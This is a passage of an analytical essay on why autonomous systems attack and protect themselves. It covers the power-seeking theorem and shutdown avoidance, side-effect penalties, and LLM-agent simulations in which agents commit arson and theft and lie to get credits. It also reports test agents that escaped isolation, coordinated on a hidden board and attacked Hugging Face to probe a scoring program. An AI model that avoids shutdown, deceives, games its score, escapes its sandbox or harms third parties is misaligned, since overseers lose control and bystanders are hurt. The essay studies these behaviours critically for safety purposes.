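The reasoning about scores holds up fairly well. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 1 point each, and the operator would refuse three of the strikes. The drone scores 7 if it obeys and 10 if it kills him. A 5-point penalty for killing him lowers that score to 5, but destroying the tower still scores 10. Each penalty discourages only one way of removing the refusals.

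A better score would count only the strikes that the operator approved, so the drone would score nothing without the operator or the tower. But it would still score higher if the operator approved more strikes, for instance because the camera angle hid a school beside the missile site.

The story also requires a drone whose software has a model of the operator and of how his messages prevent strikes, can predict what would happen without him, and is not blocked from firing at him. According to Ukrainian officials, the drones over Zaporizhzhia compared camera images with a list of objects. That process could not identify an operator as an obstacle.

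### Why many goals favour survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. A delivery robot cannot deliver when it is switched off, so survival is an instrumental goal, one pursued for the sake of another. Critics have replied that such predictions wrongly attribute human ambition to machines.

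*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies the question mathematically, using a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model consists of a finite list of situations (states), the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns points to the states, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as many points as possible.

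The paper defines the power of a state as how well a machine could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total the machine can reach from state *s* under reward function *R*, and $\mathcal D$ describes how likely each reward function is. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later points count. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the points for already being in *s*, and the fraction in front converts the total to a per-step scale.

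A small example shows why shutdown scores badly on this measure. A robot can stay indefinitely in any of four states: at the gate, in the shed, on the road, or switched off. While it is on, it can move freely among the first three, but once off it stays off. Each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is switched off receives 1/2 on average, while one that stays on and cares about the long run can settle in the best of the other three states, which gives it 3/4 on average.

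There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to the four states. The highest reward falls on "off" in 6 of them and on another state in 18, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three quarters of the assignments. With 99 states other than "off" instead of three, the share rises to 99%.

The theorem extends this counting argument. If one choice leads to a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of what another choice offers, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

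The theorem covers only exactly optimal policies in finite environments that the machine can observe completely. The result about shutdown applies to machines that maximise, or nearly maximise, their average reward over unlimited time. Irregular chance events can break the symmetry that the proof needs. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a good planner to avoid being switched off, but no direct reason to expect it to hurt anybody, and the guard robot attacks because attacking happens to be its easiest way to stay on.

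"Most reward functions" also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. In the example, 6 of the 24 arrangements make shutdown optimal, and a competent designer would pick one of those for the moment when somebody presses the off-switch. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but adds that a reward without bad incentives may be hard to find.

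A more basic objection is that many of today's weapons do not plan at all. A close-in gun only checks tracks against a fixed profile, and an image classifier has an objective only during training. In operation, neither calculates anything about its own future, so the term *qL* plays no part in its behaviour. If such a machine protects itself, it does so because someone wrote a rule to fire at whatever approaches it.

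The argument from instrumental goals thus applies mainly to machines that plan ahead or have learned from long-term rewards. Software agents built on language models, which a later section covers, may do either. How well a machine plans or learns also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on rewards that designers specify wrongly, lists limits on capability as one remedy. Developers can limit capability by holding a system close to a known baseline behaviour or stopping its training early, but this also makes the system less useful.

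### Territory and the hawk-dove game

Animals that hold a territory also have to weigh what they could gain from a fight against what they could lose. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why most animal contests end without serious injury. In the simplest version of their model, the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt. A dove displays, and retreats if the other attacks. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −10, the average payoffs are as follows.

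| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −4 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 10, so each averages −4. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 6*p* on average and a dove earns 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one fifth, which is the prize divided by the loss from injury. Hawks do better and spread when their share is below one fifth, and doves do when it is above. At one fifth, one meeting in 25 is a fight between two hawks, and everyone earns 0.8 on average, less than the 1 they would earn if all were doves.

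The less harm an injury does, the more hawks there will be. If the harm is no greater than the value of the prize, fighting is the best choice whatever the other side does. A drone that its owner can replace for a few hundred dollars comes close to meeting this condition, provided its score counts only its own losses.

A convention that the owner fights and the intruder retreats can prevent nearly all the fighting. If each animal is the owner in half of its meetings, it gets 2 in those and nothing in the rest, so it averages 1 without injury. The convention is also stable. A hawk that ignores it wins 2 when it is the owner but averages −4 when it intrudes on an owner that fights back, for an overall average of −1. A dove averages only 0.5, since it shares the prize as an owner and gets nothing as an intruder. Territorial behaviour can therefore persist through a rule based on who was there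 first, without anger or attachment to the land.

The rule fails when an intruder believes it is the owner. Suppose a share *e* of intruders make this mistake. In those meetings both sides fight and average −4 each, so the overall average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − 5*e*. At 4%, the rule does no better than the mixture of hawks and doves. At 20%, the average payoff is zero.

A hiker who wanders into a robot's patrol area isn't playing this game. He neither fights nor retreats, because he doesn't know that there is anything to contest, and a robot that follows the owner's rule attacks him anyway. Birds announce their territories by singing and wolves by scent, but an intruder can't perceive a patrol area that exists only as coordinates in a robot's memory. For an owner's rule to keep the peace, the designers have to mark the boundary in a way that likely intruders can perceive, such as a fence,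 lights or a spoken warning, and then give them time to leave. The guard robot loses 10 points each time it gives an intruder this information through a warning.

### Experiments with learning programs

Several research groups have let programs compete for resources to see whether they attack each other. In a well-known early study, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues placed two learning programs in a simple video game called Gathering. Players earned 1 point for each apple they collected, and apples grew back after a delay. Each player could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player for a set time. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to keep the other player from collecting apples.

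The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit removed a player. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often where apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. Longer removal made attacks more attractive because it gave the attacker more time alone with the apples. When a player's rate of fire changed during training, it almost always rose.

Players that gave more weight to future points attacked more, which fits the calculation for the guard robot, where a longer view raised the penalty needed to prevent an attack. When apples were very abundant, even the far-sighted players stayed peaceful, because one player could not collect them all. Players with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks help players learn harder skills, and hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a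 second game, in which two wolves got more points for catching prey together, larger networks led to more cooperation because cooperation was the harder skill.

Leibo and colleagues also compared the payoffs of aggressive and peaceful players. The game of Chicken, whose payoffs are ordered as in the hawk-dove game, was one possible pattern, but most of the Gathering settings that posed a dilemma were a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is the best choice whatever the other player does. When both players attacked, they took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an attacker never did. Being hit also did too little harm to deter attacks. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses a version of Gathering as a test environment, notes that aggression still wastes time and lowers the players' combined result.

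A related experiment produced territories. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve learning players in an orchard where an apple was more likely to grow back if other apples were nearby. If the players stripped a patch, it stayed bare until the game restarted. In this game, a single hit removed a player for 25 steps.

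Training went through three phases. For about 900 games the players got better at finding apples and learned not to fire, since firing earned them nothing. Then they became so efficient that they had picked every apple by halfway through each game, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games they learned that removing a rival left more of the last apples for themselves. They first attacked when apples were very scarce, then did so even as apples became more and more plentiful.

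The harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level. The beam kept some of the players out of the orchard at any moment, which gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the players used the orchard much less sustainably. This does not justify violence, because a hit in this game removes a player for 25 steps and kills no one, and a fishing quota would have the same effect as the beam. But an operator who watched only the total harvest would have seen an improvement while the attacks multiplied.

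In another version, only one of the twelve players could fire. It learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map and harvest there without exhausting the apples. It collected more than they did, although its reward did not depend on holding territory or excluding others. When all the players could fire and the researchers added walled areas, those with a single entrance led to the greatest inequality, because the first player to learn how to hold one could take most of the apples. On one map with a particularly rich area, the others never caught up.

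Attacks can emerge even without a score. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network without memory. The agents had to find water, energy and biomass. Those that gathered enough could copy themselves with slight random changes, and the rest died out. An attack killed every agent in a three-by-three square in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the dead had carried.

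The researchers compared agents that could see their surroundings with agents that could not. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, sighted agents attacked in about 1.5% of their actions and killed an average of 0.75 agents per attack. Blind agents attacked in 4.5% of theirs and killed an average of 0.38 per attack. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 actions for sighted agents and 1.7 for blind ones. Sight made each attack deadlier but the population less violent overall. The sighted population was also more than twice as large as the blind one.

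The reason is less clear. Blind agents tended to cluster in the corners of the map, where an attack easily hits another agent, and sighted agents may have learned to avoid one another. Each comparison rests on only four runs, and on smaller maps the blind agents' results varied so much that the contrast with sighted agents was less pronounced.

Bejjani and colleagues also weakened the weapon, so that an attack did half as much damage and no longer killed at once. The agents then attacked considerably less often, because attacking no longer helped the attacker enough for the behaviour to spread through the population. They also killed fewer agents per attack, and the population grew. Halving the damage again changed little more. A guard robot given a net instead of a rifle might likewise attack less often and do less harm per attack, if it learns from the results of its actions.

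In all these studies the researchers supplied the means of attack, and the simulated worlds had no police, no repairs and no bystanders. The results show which conditions make attack worth learning, but they can't show how often a real patrol robot would learn to attack.

### Penalising side effects

The guard robot's designers had to think of injury before they could penalise it, and they will surely fail to think of something else. One remedy is to penalise large side effects in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the machine a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the machine could achieve them. An action that greatly affects many unrelated goals probably also affects something that the designers care about but forgot to mention.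 The new reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the original reward for action *a* in state *s*. *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the highest total the machine could still achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The numerator adds up the changes, the denominator puts them on a common scale, and λ sets how much the changes count.

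Suppose the guard robot has no penalty for harm, so a warning costs 60 points and a pre-emptive attack costs 0. If the robot does nothing, the values of its auxiliary goals add up to 100. A warning changes them by 2 in total. An attack changes them by 55, because afterwards the villagers stop bringing supplies and the police close the road. The full costs are then

$$\text{warning: } 60+0.02\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } 0+0.55\lambda$$

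Warning becomes the best choice once λ exceeds about 113, even though nobody told the robot that injury is bad. But a λ above 3,000 is too large. The robot then stops warning people, because ignoring an intruder who leaves after two hours loses 120 points and has no side-effect penalty.

The method compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Comparing it with a world in which the machine had never acted would give the machine an incentive to undo what it had achieved. *Conservative Agency* gives the example of a robot that earns points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then destroys it, because the vase would have been destroyed if the robot had never acted. Similarly, a guard robot could turn an intruder away, keep the points and later let him in.

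Because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, it also penalises increases in what the machine can achieve. Suppose a technician arrives to switch the robot off. Doing nothing would end the robot's ability to pursue any goal, and attacking him would preserve it. A penalty on losses alone would allow the attack, but this formula counts the preserved ability as a large change.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the side effects to avoid included bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of these worlds. The simplest version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead and shutdown came a step later. For a machine whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on, looking only one step ahead reduces the penalty for disabling the switch from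 250 to 1 at the study's default setting. To fix this, the researchers suggest simulating several steps ahead. In the follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds, with a modest loss in task performance.

The method protects the machine's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, and this is its main weakness for a guard robot. An intruder's injury counts only if it changes what the robot can achieve. If the intruder is a stranger at a remote post and nobody will come looking for him, an attack might change the auxiliary values by 1, while a warning still changes them by 2. No value of λ then makes warning the better choice, and raising λ favours attack even more. The method therefore helps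 least in isolated places, where people most want unsupervised guards.

The method also has practical problems. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that someone has to compute the best attainable value for each auxiliary goal, that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ, and that it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version raises λ after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. For a guard robot, the first harmful outcome could be a death, and it has to be detected before λ can rise.

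Other proposals let the machine learn what people object to. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns a penalty from feedback and lets the machine give up a fixed amount of task performance to avoid side effects. An allowance of 60 points would let the guard robot warn instead of attacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that a system should keep learning human preferences during operation, so that its reward is not fixed before it starts. Both proposals need a person to see what the machine did and respond. If its owners visit the post once a month, the robot could keep attacking for weeks before anyone told it that attacking was wrong.

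## Language-model agents left to act on their own

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with software tools or a robot body. It has no equivalent of the close-in gun's target profile or the guard robot's one-line score that anyone could write down. Its behaviour comes from training on text and on feedback, so its developers learn how it behaves in a situation mostly by putting it there and watching.

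*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides such an agent into a language model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness describes the situation in words and lists the available tools. The model writes a reply that names a tool, and the harness runs that tool, adds the result to the description and calls the model again. This loop can run for days without human involvement.

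A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then use feedback to make some replies more likely and others less so. Many models are also trained on scored tasks, which brings back the incentives described in the previous section. During operation, however, the model extends a text and need not calculate a score. The text might, for example, describe two people in a lifeboat with food for one. Human writing contains stories in which they share the food and stories in which one kills the other. Which kind of story the agent acts out depends on the model, the feedback and the exact wording of the description.

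### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five copies of a simulated town and left ten agents in each for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. The fifth used a mixture of the four. The roles, tools, starting resources and rules were the same in every town.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. An agent starts with three credits and gets more if the others vote to give it a grant. It can also steal all of another agent's credits, up to ten. Other tools let an agent punch a neighbour or set fire to a building, which then burns for four hours. The agents can pass laws or remove one another if 70% vote in favour. The agents are told, in both their instructions and the tool descriptions, that violence, theft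 and arson are crimes.

The crime totals below come from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* (2026), and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Share of actions that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4.6% |
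| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5.3% |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 | Varies by model |

The Claude agents voted on 58 proposals, nearly always in favour, and added 32 articles to the town's constitution. The Gemini agents wrote and argued a great deal, burned buildings throughout the run, and were still committing crimes when it ended. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly fought, but they never voted, and all ten died. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back at once, and all the agents were dead within four days.

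The press concentrated on the Grok agents, for which Fortune (2026) reported 183 crimes and "extinction". The crimes do not appear to have killed the population, though that wording makes it sound as if they did. The Gemini agents committed nearly four times as many crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents died out after committing two. An agent dies only if it runs out of energy or the others vote to remove it, so a punch kills nobody by itself. Theft can kill indirectly, because an agent without credits can't recharge, but failing to earn credits can have the same effect.

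Grok's agents and Gemini's committed crimes at about the same rate, roughly 46 a day. Grok's committed 183 in about four days and Gemini's committed 683 in 15 days, so the totals differ mainly because the Gemini town lasted longer.

An agent with no recorded crimes could still have harmed others, because a count of punches, thefts and fires leaves out deception. Some Claude agents asked their neighbours for help, saying that they had no credits and were about to shut down, when their accounts still held credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false messages in the Claude town, more than in any other, though they counted a lie sent to five neighbours as five messages.

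### How the instructions invited violence

Agents can commit violent acts such as burning down a library only if they have tools for them. Akkil and colleagues deliberately supplied such tools to create moral dilemmas, and wrote instructions under which violence could benefit the agents. Each agent had to maintain a level of "influence", which it could do by winning votes, writing good articles or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts, including punching, intimidation and hugging. In the next sentence of the instructions, the researchers told the agents that physical violence was criminal.

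The bans were mildly worded. The instructions described theft as illegal, but also as "not recommended" and risky. According to its description, the arson tool was to be used only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which resembles guidance for playing a role. The five articles of the original constitution don't mention violence, theft or arson.

Some of the roles encouraged conflict too. The "conflict mediator" was supposed to manufacture conflict, and its role description listed physical confrontations as one way to do it. The description for the "intelligence specialist" included "Take what you can". In the Grok town, the specialist threw the first recorded punch, at the mediator, who hit back in the same minute. Within ninety minutes, the "resource strategist" had robbed the mediator as well.

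This doesn't explain why the towns differed, since the Claude agents read the same instructions and did none of these things. But it limits how far the results apply to agents in ordinary use. The experiment shows how each model responds when it is both invited to be violent and warned against it, whereas an agent that books flights, for example, receives no such invitation and has no tool for committing arson.

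There are other reasons for caution. Akkil and colleagues got the same general outcome each time they ran a town, but they published only one representative run of each, so readers can't tell how much the counts vary. They chose cheap models because the runs were long, and the makers of those models have since released newer ones. Their employer, Emergence AI, sells AI systems to businesses. The paper concludes that buyers should test whole populations of agents and not just single models, which would create demand for the kind of platform the company has built. Akkil and colleagues did release their prompts and logs, so outsiders can check the counts.

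Those counts need checking. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own online account, gives the Gemini total as 683, as the press does. For the mixed town, IBTimes UK gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown attributes 28 fires to an agent called Flora, while a narrative in the appendix attributes 56 to it. Errors of this size could not explain the difference between 0 and 683, but they might explain smaller differences.

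### What companions change

The mixed town made it possible to test whether an agent's conduct depends on the agents around it. One Claude agent, Kade, was assigned the role of "risk researcher" and told to take the risks that others avoid. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the town where every agent ran on Claude, and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town.

All three of Kade's violations in the run came from a quarrel with Flora, an agent that ran on Gemini. Flora began burning buildings on the fourth day, and by the tenth it had burned down both Kade's home and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora ("You burned my home twice") and then stole credits from it twice. The total of three includes the threat, although elsewhere the paper counts only punches, thefts and fires as crimes.

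Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, in which an agent takes on the norms of the population around it. The numbers alone are weak evidence for any change. If Kade's chance of a violation had been 3 in 4,122 in both towns, the expected number of violations in the all-Claude town would have been 1.3, and there would have been none about 26% of the time.

The circumstances are better evidence. Kade named the provocation in its message and attacked the arsonist who had burned down its house. But this would fit just as well if Kade had always had the same tendency to retaliate, since nobody in the Claude town burned down its house. An agent that had absorbed an arsonist's norms would presumably also have attacked somebody who had done it no harm. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, lived beside the same arsonist and committed no violations in about 4,000 actions.

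A developer who has tested an agent only among well-behaved copies of itself doesn't know how it responds to provocation, whichever explanation is right. The cause affects the remedy, though. If bad company gradually changes an agent's conduct, the developer has to limit how long the agent spends in it. If the agent simply retaliates, the developer can provoke it deliberately before release and see what it does. (Whether a single agent's conduct drifts over a long run is a separate question, for a later section.)

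Company can also make an agent more peaceful. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the law-abiding majority restrained them. The fall could also come from a lack of retaliation. Suppose that agents commit *n* unprovoked acts of violence, and that every act, provoked or not, leads to *r* acts of retaliation on average. If *r* is below 1, the total is

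$$N = n + nr + nr^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

With *r* at 0.9, each unprovoked punch leads to ten acts of violence, including the punch itself. If the neighbours never hit back, *r* is zero and the punch is the only one, so violence falls tenfold even if agents start fights just as often. The log of the Grok town records such chains, in which punches led to threats and threats to thefts. It is unclear whether this explains the whole fall, partly because only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok and one of them, the intelligence specialist, committed nine of their ten violations.

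The violation rate of Gemini's agents changed less, from 5.3% to 4.2%. Two of the three, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. The third, the conflict mediator, broke the rules in 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% for Flora, although its role called for confrontation. Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role. Results for Kade's role support this, since the rate was 0.07% with Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% with Grok in its own town. But Flora's rate was thirteen times the mediator's, though both ran on the same model in the same town, so the model alone is not enough to predict what a particular agent will do.

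The crime count in the mixed town levelled off towards the end. Only three of the ten agents were still alive at the end, so the count may have levelled off because fewer agents were left to commit crimes. The paper suggests instead that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had learned restraint.

### Agents with nothing to eat

The five towns began with the same resources, so comparing them doesn't reveal how hunger affects agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested this more directly, in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that compete for food. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Each agent used one unit per step standing still and two moving, so neither could last much beyond 20 steps without more energy. An attack killed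 the other agent and gave the attacker its energy. The instructions explained this but did not tell the agents to survive or to pursue any other goal.

The two researchers also ran a version with one extra sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they ordered single agents to fetch a treasure beyond a deadly poison zone. The table shows the share of trials in which each model attacked and the share in which it followed the order despite the poison.

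| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the order despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The samples are tiny. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, and the published averages and standard deviations fit six trials per model. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five trials out of six, and in one out of six when the prompt mentioned a game. If mentioning a game made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time. An attack rate of zero is not very reassuring either, because a model that attacks in one encounter out of three has a 9% chance of getting through six without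 an attack.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that these models learned something like a survival instinct from human writing, because people write so much about staying alive. That source is plausible, but "instinct" suggests a single drive, which doesn't fit the last column of the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials when it was starving, yet it entered the poison every time it was ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and gave away some of its own energy in five out of six trials, but it usually refused to enter the poison. If a drive to survive explained the killing, the model that killed should also have avoided the poison.

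These results are easier to understand if each agent continues the story that its instructions have started. Two starving strangers, with a note that one can kill the other for energy, make one kind of story. An order to fetch a treasure makes another. The extra sentence about a game changed nothing in the world of the simulation, but with it GPT-4o attacked once instead of five times. Masumori and Ikegami read the drop as a sign that the original attacks were genuine, since the agent attacked less when it was only playing. It could equally mean that the attacks depended on the wording from the start. (Agents that behave differently when they recognise a test are a further problem, for the section on prediction.)

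The paper's table doesn't support its further claim that larger models are more aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper counts among the larger models, never attacked.

### Aggression in times of plenty

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, found that agents with plenty of food were among the least peaceful, which suggests that hunger was not the main cause of aggression. Each run began with 20 agents on a grid, where they could look for food, give energy to a neighbour or take it, have offspring, and leave written notes for others to find. All ran on the same model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each agent random personality traits, including a degree of dominance, partly to offset the cooperative habits that models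 acquire from feedback. Another language model, Claude, then read the logs and tagged behaviours such as aggression and altruism.

Conflict was rare under all conditions, which *TerraLingua* attributes to training on human feedback. Generous acts often outnumbered selfish ones. In a run with scarce food, one agent twice took energy from another, which took some back and announced that it would defend itself. The first agent proposed a written record of their mutual thefts and then left to look for food elsewhere. In the Grok town, a similar exchange had started a chain of retaliation.

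When food was plentiful and evenly spread, aggression and territorial claims were more common than in most of the conditions with scarce food. Claude tagged about nine acts of aggression and five or six territorial claims per 100 agents. Agents defending an area drained the energy of others that entered it. One note reads "This area is under my control. trespassers will be dealt with." This is the kind of readable warning recommended in the earlier discussion of territory, although an intruder had to step onto the same square to read it.

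The highest rate of aggression by individual agents, about 12 aggressive acts per 100, occurred where food was scarce and no agent could read the notes. In the other worlds, agents used notes to record where food was, propose rules and assign tasks. Without readable notes, they split into more and smaller groups and helped one another less. The ability to keep a shared record therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of food.

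The comparison doesn't show that plentiful food makes agents violent, because the groups also differed in memory and in whom they met. The agents with plentiful food remembered the last 20 steps, while those in the basic version of the scarce world saw only the current one, so the agents with longer memories may have had more past conflicts to retaliate for. About 32% of contacts were with outsiders where food was plentiful, compared with 8% in the basic scarce world. The tags count aggression per agent, not per contact, so meeting more outsiders could raise the count by giving an agent more chances to fight one.

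### Why scarcity explains so little

Scarcity did predict attacks in Leibo and colleagues' apple-gathering game, but those programs had learned from the points they earned. The language models in the studies above did not learn from their payoffs in this way, because their developers had finished training them beforehand. During a run, hunger was only a line in the description they received.

Scarcity also makes a neighbour's energy more valuable, which favours attack, and its help more valuable, which favours sparing it. Let *e* be the energy gained from an attack and *h* the value of the help the neighbour would give if it lived. Attacking is worthwhile if *e* is greater than *h*. When there is no food anywhere, *h* is zero, because the neighbour has nothing to find or share. When food is patchy, a neighbour that reports where to find it can be worth far more than the energy the neighbour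 carries. When food is everywhere, nobody needs help, so *h* is low again and an agent loses little by driving others away. Aggression would then be highest at both extremes, which fits the attacks in the foodless world and the territorial claims in the rich one. *TerraLingua* explains its result similarly, arguing that moderate scarcity made collective strategies more valuable.

This is a guess that reconciles two experiments on different models, and the difference between the models alone might explain the different results. Payoffs alone clearly don't determine whether a model attacks, because five of Masumori and Ikegami's eight models never attacked even with *h* at zero. GPT-4o occasionally attacked in a larger world that had food. To find out what scarcity does, researchers would have to test the same models, with the same memory, in worlds that differ only in the amount of food, and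 run many more than six trials.

Operators can't keep agents peaceful just by keeping them well supplied. Giving a group of patrol robots spare batteries, for example, removes one reason for them to fight over a charging point, but also one reason to cooperate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in these simulations could hurt only one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents were running in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

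According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had provoked them. If METR is right, they attacked Hugging Face for much the same reason that the drone in Colonel Tucker Hamilton's thought experiment attacked its operator, because a third party stood in the way of a better score. The attack still counts as aggression as defined here, since OpenAI did not intend the harm and the task did not require it.

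It is harder to establish why agents acted than to count what they did. Investigators can read what agents wrote to one another and what they wrote before acting. But a language model's stated reasons may not be what caused its action, so METR's cautious wording was appropriate.

Because the agents shared a board, one agent's idea could reach hundreds of others, so the 700 failures were not independent. If all 1,200 agents had been truly isolated, only their training and task would have linked their decisions to attack. Kade broke a rule only after losing its home, but for an agent on the OpenAI board, a message from another agent may have been enough.

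Unsanctioned actions also turn up in smaller tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found them in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate probably lies between 4% and 14%. An unsanctioned action need not hurt anyone, and the rate will differ for other models and tasks. At the observed rate, an operator who starts 1,200 runs should expect unsanctioned actions in about 98 of them, even if the agents never communicate.

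### Whether supervision would have helped

Nobody stepped in to stop the agents in any of the five towns, yet the number of crimes per town ranged from 0 to 683. The lack of a supervisor therefore can't explain why the Gemini agents set fires and the Claude agents did not, though it can explain why the fires went on for 15 days. None of the three simulation studies included a supervised group for comparison, so we can only infer how much a supervisor would have prevented.

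The Hugging Face attack looks similar. The agents' interest in the scoring program came from the test and their training, and they would have had it with or without an engineer watching. The failed isolation gave them the opportunity, but isolation is a limit meant to work whether or not anyone is watching. The lack of effective supervision gave them time. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

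A person could not have approved each of the 70,489 actions that agents took in the five towns, but some harmful acts would have been easy to detect. Punching, stealing and setting fires each required a separately named tool, so a few lines of code could have alerted a person to the first fire. Lies are harder to detect. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception, and it flagged 28 actions in the mixed town. When checked against the records, 12 were deceptive and 7 were not, while the other 9 could not be verified. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of arson, so a supervisor who relied on this monitor might have punished an agent for reporting a real fire.

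A supervisor's delay also does more harm when agents react to one another. The formula for expected wrongful acts in the first section assumes that errors are independent, so each hour of delay adds the same number of acts. If each act provokes an average of 0.9 others, stopping one unprovoked act early prevents ten on average, including that one. Continued harm by one agent can also provoke harm from another that would otherwise have done none. Flora set its first fires on the fourth day, and Kade broke its first rule on the tenth. If somebody had taken the arson tool away from Flora in those six days, Kade would probably have finished the run with no violations.

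## What happens when two autonomous systems react to each other

In the simulated towns, one punch could start a chain of retaliation because the agents reacted to one another's actions. Two much simpler programs can also react to each other and produce a result that neither owner wanted, even when each follows a sensible rule and works correctly.

### The 23-million-dollar book

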